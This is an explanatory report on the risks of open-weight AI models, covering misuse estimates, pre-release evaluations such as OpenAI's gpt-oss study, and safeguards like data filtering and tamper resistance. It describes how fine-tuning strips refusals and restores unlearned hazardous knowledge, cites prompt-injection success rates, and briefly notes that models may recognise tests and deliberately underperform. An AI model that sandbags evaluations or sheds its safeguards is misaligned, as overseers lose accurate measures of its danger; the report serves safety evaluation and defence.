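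Fortune (2026) quotes Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, as saying that attackers already use AI agents without guardrails, and that open models are the fastest way to give all defenders the same abilities. His company's business depends on open models, though he was also describing something that had just happened to it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, the nonprofit that tested GLM-5.2, told The Next Web that this argument is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

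Both arguments apply to some defenders. A company with its own security staff and powerful computers can use an open-weight model as Hugging Face did. A small clinic will benefit only if its software suppliers use such models to find flaws, and only after it installs their fixes. The balance also depends on the type of harm. Finding a software flaw is useful to both attackers and defenders, but an image generator that can produce child abuse images does almost nothing to help anyone prevent them.

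### Biological misuse

Open-weight models do well on tests of biological knowledge. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about laboratory know-how and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. By that measure, gpt-oss-120b added little to what was already available. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best models now outperform experts with PhDs at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

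It is much less clear what this allows an attacker to do. Kapoor and colleagues cited two early studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the relevant information compared with the internet alone. Those studies tested much weaker models, so they are weak evidence about current ones. The paper also argued that information may not be the main obstacle, because an attacker also has to obtain materials and carry out difficult work, and that argument may have held up better.

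A written test can't show whether a model would help a beginner through that work. That would take an experiment in which some people had the model, others had only the internet, and both groups attempted safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 measured how often the model answered sensitive biology questions, but not whether its answers were correct.

The arithmetic of marginal risk is also least reliable here, because attacks are rare and could be extremely harmful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that somebody attempts a mass attack once every ten years, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack would kill a million people. Expected deaths are then 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 a year. A release that raised the chance of success to 1.05% would add 50 expected deaths a year, and one that raised it to 1.5% would add 500, but nobody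 could distinguish the two cases with a knowledge test.

*Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that governments could wait for a small disaster before restricting open models. It notes that the typical attack in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups killed nobody, and that common agents such as anthrax and ricin are hard to use on a large scale. AI is likely to make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack would probably come first and cause a political reaction.

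The main weakness in this argument, which the essay acknowledges, is that attempts may be too rare to give a warning in time. If attempts average one every ten years, the chance of at least one in a given six months is about 5%. Even at one a year, it is only about 39%. The essay predicts that AI will make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would alarm governments. But a wave of hacking would be little evidence of how dangerous the models were in biology, and by the time anyone found out, the weights would already be in circulation.

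## What must an evaluation before release test?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test the model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards. Testing lowers the risk only if a bad result would lead the developer to withhold or retrain the model, or lead other people to prepare for its release.

As an invented example, suppose a new model has a 10% chance of adding $50 million of harm a year and a 90% chance of adding none, so the expected harm is $5 million a year. Suppose also that a test would detect the danger 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the developer withholds the model after a bad result, expected harm falls to $2 million. If it publishes the model but warns defenders, who then prevent a fifth of the harm, expected harm falls only to $4.4 million. If it publishes and warns nobody, expected harm stays at $5 million.

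A good result can also mislead. In this example, it lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 4%. A developer that takes the result as proof of safety might publish a model it would otherwise have held back.

Developers should decide before they test which results would stop a release, because a bad score is easy to explain away just before launch. Tse and colleagues add that developers who intend to publish the weights should start this testing at a lower level of model ability, because they will not have a host's controls to reduce the risk.

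### Testing the version an attacker would build

Attackers can modify a downloaded model, so the evaluation should test the strongest version that a capable outsider could make, with its refusals removed and its dangerous skills improved by further training.

Testing only the released version of an open-weight model can miss what it can do after fine-tuning. The released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form questions about the stages of a biological attack because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI fine-tuned the model, it scored above the company's estimate of human experts' score, which was about 20%.

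The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. Yet *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes tests with malicious fine-tuning as uncommon.

The shipped version still needs testing, because most users will never modify it. A company that runs an open-weight model as an assistant needs to know whether a stranger can take control of the model by hiding instructions in an email, an attack called prompt injection. The user is the victim of such an attack, and so has good reason to leave the safeguards in place. The security firm Gray Swan measured this risk in a public tracker of AI hazards. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI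 Models*, attackers given 15 tries compromised Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time.

### What tampering tests can estimate

Prompt tests can always miss a worse answer. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether changing the model itself brings testers closer to the worst case.

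They started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove hazardous biological knowledge. They saved eight versions from each method and added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65. They then attacked every version with five prompt-based methods and six kinds of tampering, and gave it a multiple-choice biology test on which guessing scores 25%. These are the results for the original model and three of the more successful unlearning methods:

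| Version of the model | Score before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |

A tester who tried only prompts on the "representation rerouting" version would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone. Fine-tuning brought back nearly all of it with at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and took less computing than the best automated searches for prompts.

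The better of two fine-tuning methods matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues had chosen those prompt attacks themselves, so as a harder test, team members at AISI ran an attack that they kept secret from the other researchers. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

For a hosted model, a fine-tuning test gives a fairly cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might achieve, though it underestimated them in five of 65 cases. The estimate isn't cautious for an open-weight model, because attackers can fine-tune the model too, and those with more data or a better method may get further than the tester. The experiments covered versions of only one small model, and Che and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently.

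Researchers haven't settled on a standard way to test tamper resistance. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that studies differ in the attacks they use, the attackers they assume and how they measure success. A developer that says its model withstood "fine-tuning attacks" may have tried far weaker attacks than a competitor that says the same.

### How strong an attacker should testers imagine?

Testers can't try everything, so they need to decide which attackers to imitate. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, James Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker by six attributes before they test: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and infrastructure, money, and time.

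He compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that few describe an attacker this fully. Magic, a company that builds coding models, came closest by describing a talented computer-science undergraduate who works for three months and spends $1 million on computing. Other policies refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without defining those terms. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no such description, although they can do the least about misuse after release.

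The number of attempts an evaluation assumes can greatly change its result. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a hacking task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.98^*k*, which is about 10% for five attempts and 87% for 100. Zhang points out that the right number depends on how much time and money the attacker has.

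When a model's weights are open, a novice with no money can download a version that a skilled group has already fine-tuned. So even if the developer is worried about novices, the tester should base the fine-tuning budget on the most capable group likely to share its work, and then test what a novice could do with the resulting model.

An evaluation can also assume too strong an attacker. An organisation that could train an equally good model from scratch gains little from a release, so its abilities are a poor guide to the risk the release adds. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker who had expertise in AI training, good infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but who could not build a comparable model independently. For comparison, Zhang cites a scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, on which a professional criminal working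 alone has a few weeks and at most $10,000.

A developer could also fine-tune the model at several budgets and report how the scores rise with spending. If $10,000 of fine-tuning achieves nearly as much as $1 million, many more people can build a dangerous version.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, is the most detailed public example of this kind of evaluation. The company focused on biology and cybersecurity. It left out a third danger it tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because it considered gpt-oss far from a serious level and didn't expect a little more training to change that.

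The researchers first used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals. They had the model try many answers and rewarded the ones that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests.

They then tried to make it better at dangerous work. For biology, they trained it to search the web while answering, and used public and internal datasets. It was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, so they also had another model insert errors into real instructions to create practice examples. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, which it attempted on an isolated computer with standard security tools.

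They compared the result with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
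|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 1 point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological attacks | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search |
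| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, could not include Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking in its tests because they came out too late. gpt-oss still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions, even after training aimed at this weakness.

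Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. The score on professional hacking challenges rose by less than the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web search contributed useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. Several other attempts to improve the score gained no more than four percentage points.

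The researchers also estimated how much repeated attempts would help. Attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reasons, so the researchers used a version of the formula for *k* attempts in which extra attempts gradually add less. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded program could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

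The simulated networks gave less information than the other tests because every model scored zero without hints. Those scores suggest that none of the models could carry out a long attack alone, but they don't show which model is closest to succeeding.

OpenAI concluded from its study that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open-weight models already offered, but would not substantially advance it. It judged the marginal risk small and cited the study as one reason for publishing the weights. But it cautioned that the results were noisy and that a series of small increases in capability could still add up to a dangerous level.

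OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models it compared with gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated them and erred on the side of caution by overstating how much gpt-oss added. For biology, however, it used o3 with its refusals removed as a stand-in for a jailbroken model, and that baseline can understate the risk of a release.

### The outside review of OpenAI's method

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and published its recommendations alongside OpenAI's responses. It had asked OpenAI to report refusals before and after fine-tuning, so that readers could tell whether a model was refusing to answer or was unable to. OpenAI responded with several graphs for a version of gpt-oss changed only to remove its refusals, and gave details of how it had removed them.

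METR also asked for clear criteria for the High level, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI published none and said it decides through a "holistic" process in which test results are one consideration.

This is a serious gap because the reassurance about gpt-oss depends largely on its staying below o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. Without the criteria, outsiders can't tell how close o3 was to the High threshold or whether a somewhat stronger gpt-oss would have stopped the release. The threshold was not far off, since OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent a month before the release and treated it as High in biology.

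### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Before releasing Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines had its own staff test the models' knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The staff also tried a wide range of harmful requests, some involving tools. They then paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in text, images and audio and across 17 languages.

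Four outside organisations also had early access:

- Scale AI looked for ways to make the models break the company's rules.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the models could tell when someone was testing them.

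Finally, the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its weapons and cyber tests. It found that the models remained comparable to existing open-weight models, and concluded that releasing them was "not likely to add material risk" beyond what such models already posed.

That is a narrower claim than saying Inkling is safe. If existing open-weight models are dangerous, Inkling could be just as dangerous and still pass. The same conclusion would be harder to reach for the first open-weight model that is more capable than the others. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its method will have to change as its models near the frontier.

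The company's account contains no scores, so readers can't judge what "comparable" means or how large a difference the tests could have detected. It describes fine-tuning for compliance, but not the further training in biology and hacking that OpenAI gave gpt-oss. That omission may matter less than it seems, because OpenAI attributed most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding web search. Even so, an outsider could build a stronger version of Inkling than one fine-tuned only for compliance.

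Even so, Thinking Machines did more than most developers of open-weight models. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, 2026) that developers took their evaluation practices largely from closed models and have not adjusted them to the particular risks of open weights. They propose a set of "proportional evaluation approaches" and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family fulfilled all four of the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none of the four.

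A count of model families gives a small model the same weight as one near the frontier, so the count doesn't show that 36 developers took dangerous risks. Stephen Casper co-wrote both this review and the tampering study by Che and colleagues, so the two aren't fully independent evidence that current practice falls short.

### Why "no significant difference" can hide added risk

Before an open release, evaluators often find that a new model is no better at dangerous tasks than the models people can already download. This finding is weaker evidence when they have tested only a few tasks.

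Suppose a tester gives two models 100 hacking tasks each. The existing model solves 27 and the new one 30, a difference of 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for the difference is approximately:

0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.27 × 0.73 / 100) = 0.03 ± 0.125

The interval runs from about −9.5 to +15.5 points. It includes zero, so the tester can truthfully report no significant difference. But it also includes an increase of 15 points, which would mean that the new model solves over 50% more tasks than the old one.

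A test that gives the old and new models 100 tasks each will usually miss even a large increase in success rate. If the true rate rose from 27% to 37%, the test would find a significant difference only about a third of the time. A developer that wants to release the new model therefore has a perverse incentive to run a small test.

It would be better to state in advance the largest increase the developer would accept and count the result as reassuring only if the whole interval is below that limit. With a limit of 5 points, the result in the example would not be reassuring. If the observed difference stayed at 3 points, each model would have to attempt about 3,900 tasks to bring the top of the interval below 5.

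Testers can narrow the interval by giving both models the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Suppose the new model solved nine tasks that the old one failed, and the old one solved six that the new one failed. The difference is still 3 points, but the interval narrows to between about −4.6 and +10.6, which still doesn't rule out a substantial increase. It narrows because tasks that both models solve or both fail no longer add noise.

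Tests of dangerous knowledge are often small because experts have to write the questions. The gpt-oss study included 101 text-only questions on virology, 70 on specialised biology and 52 on troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Asking each question several times, as the developer of the AI model Beam did in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), evens out random variation in the answers. But asking 52 questions three times each is not equivalent to asking 156 independent questions, and the model may still be unusually good or bad at the particular subjects they cover.

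Several small tests that agree are stronger evidence than any one of them. OpenAI had results from eight biology tests, including SecureBio's four, and gpt-oss did not score much higher than o3 on them. But the tests all used the same fine-tuned model, so if OpenAI failed to bring out its full ability, all of the results would be too low.

### What no test before release can settle

Even a large and careful test measures something simpler than an attack. Most of the biology questions in the gpt-oss study were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. Trials with people are more realistic. Zhang describes one from March 2026 in which novices who could use several leading AI models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices who had only internet search. But that trial tested only how well people answered questions, and any trial's result depends heavily on who takes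 part and how long they have.

People will also use an open-weight model with tools that didn't exist when the developer tested it. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with a simple browser or a command line. The company acknowledged that more elaborate software, which keeps track of progress and divides work among several copies of the model, had improved results in other research. It also did not train the model on the dangerous documents it had filtered out of the original training data, which might have taught the model more than reinforcement learning did. Someone may do both later, and for less money. If the cost of fine-tuning halved every year, an attack that cost $4 million at release would cost $250,000 after four years.

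The developer can retest the model as methods improve, but by then other people will have produced many modified versions of it. Casper and colleagues describe evaluating thousands of modified models as an unsolved problem, partly because each tampering test requires its own fine-tuning, which takes a lot of computing power.

Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. If a model can tell an artificial hacking exercise from a real network, it may refuse, behave unusually well or deliberately do badly in the exercise, and its score will then understate its ability. Fine-tuning on successful examples can partly remedy this by bringing out abilities that ordinary prompts don't. Reinforcement learning is less dependable because it can't reward a model that never succeeds in training. Apollo Research's work on Inkling covered test recognition, but a finding that a model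 showed no sign of recognising tests applies only to the tests tried.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests could show that an AI system was dangerous but not that it was safe. Developers of closed models have the same difficulty. According to Zhang, Anthropic admitted that month that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Because the model was closed, Anthropic could still monitor how people used it.

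The hardest decision is whether to release a model after a reassuring test result. The company making that decision usually also designed the test and stands to gain from the release. It chooses which attacker to imagine, which models to compare against and how much risk to accept. Beam's developer, for example, rated its own model's effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and says that outside evaluations supported these ratings where they were available.

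iAfrica notes that most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, although it also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Commercial ties of this kind are common among testers and don't prove bias. In this case Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection.

An outside tester who only reads the developer's results can't tell whether the developer seriously tried to make the model dangerous through fine-tuning, because a weak attempt and a safe model both produce low scores. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its fine-tuned gpt-oss, and publishing them would have been reckless. Outsiders who doubt the scores therefore have to rebuild the dangerous version, and matching the attacker OpenAI imagined could cost them more than a million dollars.

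## Can safeguards survive modification by users?

An evaluator who tests an open-weight model with its refusals removed assumes that an attacker can remove them too. As long as removing them is easy, the evaluator has to judge the model by the most harmful things it can do, and can count only a lack of dangerous abilities as protection. If a safeguard survived modification, a developer could publish a model that would be too dangerous to release without it.

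Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removing one laborious. Since modified copies spread, the important measure of a safeguard is how much money, skill and data the most capable person willing to publish a modified copy would need to remove it.

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. They can also train a finished model to forget the material or to resist learning it again. Filtering has had better results so far, though those results come from small models.

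### Filtering biology out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that had never read about a subject would be hard to teach about it later. It used harmless biology related to weapons research as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which an AI model extracted from about 15,000 relevant scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier selects which of the remaining documents to keep. Building and running the filter took 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

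In one test, the keyword list alone flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They compared an unfiltered model with versions that used the keyword list alone or with the classifier:

| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, each answer scored separately | General knowledge |
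|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords, with the classifier added for the last stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

Guessing scores 25% on both biology tests. On the second, which doesn't let the model compare the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Scores on the first, a multiple-choice test, are harder to interpret because models can exploit clues in the options. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of that test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Averaged over four general tests, the filtered models scored between half a point below and two points above the unfiltered model.

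The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant papers over 10,000 steps. They did the same to models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations on a chosen subject. This is the "representation rerouting" that Che and colleagues undid with at most 16 steps. Filtering resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best of the defences applied after training. It also survived fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own business is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

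### How much protection is 10,000 steps?

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the text in the original training. They also describe the *Deep Ignorance* result less favourably, as showing that up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning will recover the lost performance. Some of these researchers work at AISI, which took part in *Deep Ignorance*, so the criticism does not come from a rival group.

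O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think the real obstacle is finding good training text. The benchmark they used, including its collections of papers, cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But somebody has to assemble it only once, and they say it is not well understood how the collection's quality affects the attack.

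The filter's keywords, the attacker's training text and the test questions also all came from the same benchmark, so the filter targeted exactly what the test measured. A developer filtering for real threats would have to decide which parts of biology are dangerous, and O'Brien and colleagues did not attempt this.

### When the answer is in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and preceded each with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Models trained on filtered data did well, much like the unfiltered model. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed even with the abstract, so combining the two methods protects against more attacks than either does alone. None of the safeguards they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

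They note that if a search tool can find the text, a person could find it too, which limits how much the model adds. That is a fair reply for a single fact but a weaker one for a long project, where the model might find, compare and apply dozens of papers that a novice would not know to look for. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, but know of no test of whether the same is true of large models. If it is, a model that lacks knowledge of a field would still be at a disadvantage even with web access.

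O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology by having Claude rewrite the papers with errors and mixing the results into the last stage of training. The false papers did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and they often raised the biology scores, perhaps because they still made the models familiar with the subject.

### Larger models and other subjects

Anthropic tested filtering on its own models at about the same time. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report this as a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. Other abilities did not decline significantly. However, the unfiltered model did so poorly on the weapons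 questions that the experiment provides little evidence about filtering a strong model. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning attacks to future work.

A Claude model following written instructions was the best of the tested classifiers at spotting harmful samples. But when the researchers added it as a second check on the real training data, the trained model's score on the weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. This side result is a reason for concern about judging a filter by its accuracy on sample documents.

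*Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, published in January 2026 by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, tests a filter that removes single tokens from training data instead of whole documents. The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model with 1.8 billion weights trained on the filtered data did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing.

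Filtering seems to have a larger effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed close on everything else. This is encouraging, but the largest of these models had less than a five-hundredth as many weights as Kimi K3, and a model that is far behind on a subject may still be easy to retrain on it.

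Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins, especially at the larger sizes, and about as well on others. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this cost between $47 and $79.

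Restoring the model with 3 billion weights took about three to six times as much computing as restoring the one with 650 million, roughly in proportion to their size. If that continued, restoring a model a thousand times larger would cost up to $79,000. Two sizes are too few to establish the trend, and language models may behave differently. But $79,000 is well within the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for an attacker on gpt-oss.

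These results matter for models already in use, because the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two open-weight biology models, filtered viral data as a safeguard. Protein sequences are mostly public, so an attacker doesn't face the shortage of data that O'Brien and colleagues relied on. However, Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed examples from a viral family to do well on it, and that examples from other families were not enough. They suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data, which would make it harder for an attacker to retrain a model on what a filter had removed.

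### Where filtering has failed

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues call the filtering ineffective, citing the company's own fine-tuning study. They can't say exactly why, because developers rarely report how much text they removed or how much computing they used to find it. Web search may partly explain this, because OpenAI let the fine-tuned model search, and *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering fails when the missing information is supplied.

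Filtering also does little to prevent behaviour that requires no special knowledge. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered harmful and toxic text out of the training data as part of a broader safety method. O'Brien and colleagues tested those models and found that the filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. A few bad examples in the prompt could also bring out harmful answers.

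O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference is between knowledge and inclination. The details of a laboratory technique appear in a small share of documents, and a model that was never trained on them can't easily reconstruct them. Insulting people or agreeing to a criminal request takes only ordinary language, which a model learns from all its training data. This guess fits the results so far, but no experiment has tested it directly.

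Cyber skill is the hardest case for filtering, because so much of it is ordinary programming. A model finds flaws by reading code closely and noticing where it goes wrong, as a good coding assistant does. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. It probably can't do much, since gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because of general weaknesses that developers are working hard to fix for all users. A filter could remove published attack code and manuals, but a strong programmer could probably do without many of them. Filtering is the best safeguard available, but it is weakest against cyberattacks, where open-weight models have shown the clearest danger.

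### Training a model to resist tampering

Che and colleagues found in their tests that unlearning was easy to undo. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a more ambitious method called TAR. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates hostile fine-tuning, measures how much dangerous ability comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would restore less of it.

Let θ stand for the model's weights and A(θ) for the weights after an attack. The developer looks for a θ that satisfies two conditions:

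- the useful ability of θ stays high
- the dangerous ability of A(θ) stays low, for every attack A that somebody might try

The second condition is harder to meet, because a developer can simulate only some attacks and a real attacker can choose another. Each simulated attack also adds to the cost of training.

Later evaluations were much less favourable than the original claims. Qi and colleagues reported in December 2024 that such defences could fail when the attacker's settings changed, and Che and colleagues found further failures in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because both groups had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

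Other defences show the same pattern as TAR. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but under outside attack the best defences last only several hundred steps. This can happen without dishonesty, because developers tune a defence against the attacks they know, while an outsider keeps trying until something works. Evaluators should therefore give little credit to claims of tamper resistance that only a defence's developers have tested, even for the newest defences.

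*DETER* (2026) combines the two approaches. The developer keeps the text that a filter catches and uses it during the original training to make the model harder to teach. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) similarly aims to prepare a model before release to resist learning a forbidden skill, whether or not it already had that skill. Both methods date from autumn 2026, so outsiders have had little time to attack them.

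Few developers have reported using any of these methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025. The developers of six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, some in only a sentence or two, and none mentioned training their models to resist tampering. Developers may use safeguards they don't document, but an evaluator can't take those into account.

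### Leaving part of the model out

A developer may want to keep a dangerous ability for approved users, such as vaccine researchers, and still publish the rest of the model. GRAM, a method from Roland and colleagues, allows this with one training run. It adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, but the shared weights learn from it only some of the time. Deleting the module afterwards removes much of the ability.

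Tests of GRAM used a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. With a module deleted, the model resisted fine-tuning about as well as a model trained on filtered data and much better than one modified by unlearning. GRAM also did far better than filtering when only part of the sensitive data was labeled, as is usual with web text.

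Roland and colleagues tested only a mild attack, however. It used about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect that a better-equipped attacker would recover part of the ability. They also trained the cybersecurity module on academic papers and the shared weights on ordinary code, so the experiment doesn't show that hacking ability can be separated from programming ability.

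A model also keeps some ability on a topic after the module for that topic is deleted. In an earlier test on children's stories, a model with one topic's module deleted handled that topic as well as an ordinary model that was 61% of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model at 65%. Stories on different topics share most of their language, and the same may be true of neighbouring sciences.

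*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to do this after a model's main training. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many blocks called experts and use only a few for each token. The developer adds new experts, trains the hazardous knowledge into them while it fades from the old ones, and removes the new experts before publishing the model. This would spare the developer from retraining the model from scratch, but the removed experts would have to be kept secure, because anyone who stole them could restore the hazardous ability without collecting any data.

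Another option is to publish most of a model's layers and run the rest on the developer's server. Users can't run the complete model on their own, so Casper and colleagues don't count this as an open-weight release in the usual sense. A language model would have to contact the server for every token, which slows it down. Attackers can reconstruct small withheld portions fairly easily, and nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold to prevent this.

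### How can outsiders check a filter?

A developer that relies on filtering asks others to trust that it removed the right text. If it publishes the training data, outsiders can search for dangerous documents that the filter missed, much as Spiesberger and colleagues found test questions that Ai2's filter had missed. They would also need the removed text to check whether the filter threw away harmless medical documents, or worked well in English but badly in Chinese.

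Publishing the removed text would defeat the filter's purpose by giving attackers a ready-made collection for fine-tuning, the one thing O'Brien and colleagues think is hard to get. They published their code and 18 models, including an unfiltered one for comparison, but held back the removed documents. Other researchers can therefore measure the filter's effect on the models without reading the removed text. Maiwald and colleagues went further and withheld their models, data and fine-tuning code, so anyone checking their results has to repeat the work from the paper's description.

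Publishing filtered data can reveal what was removed if anyone can compare it with a public original. LAION therefore deleted millions of other entries along with the illegal links, to make the illegal ones harder to identify. A crude keyword filter has a similar effect by accident, since much of what it removes is harmless. A more precise filter would damage the model less but leave attackers a more useful list of removed material, so developers who intend to publish the data can't simply aim for the most accurate filter.

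Casper and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that could show, without revealing the data, that a developer excluded certain material from training. These proofs currently require far too much computing for training runs with trillions of data points. They would also prove only that the excluded text was absent, and a model may have learned the same facts from other text.

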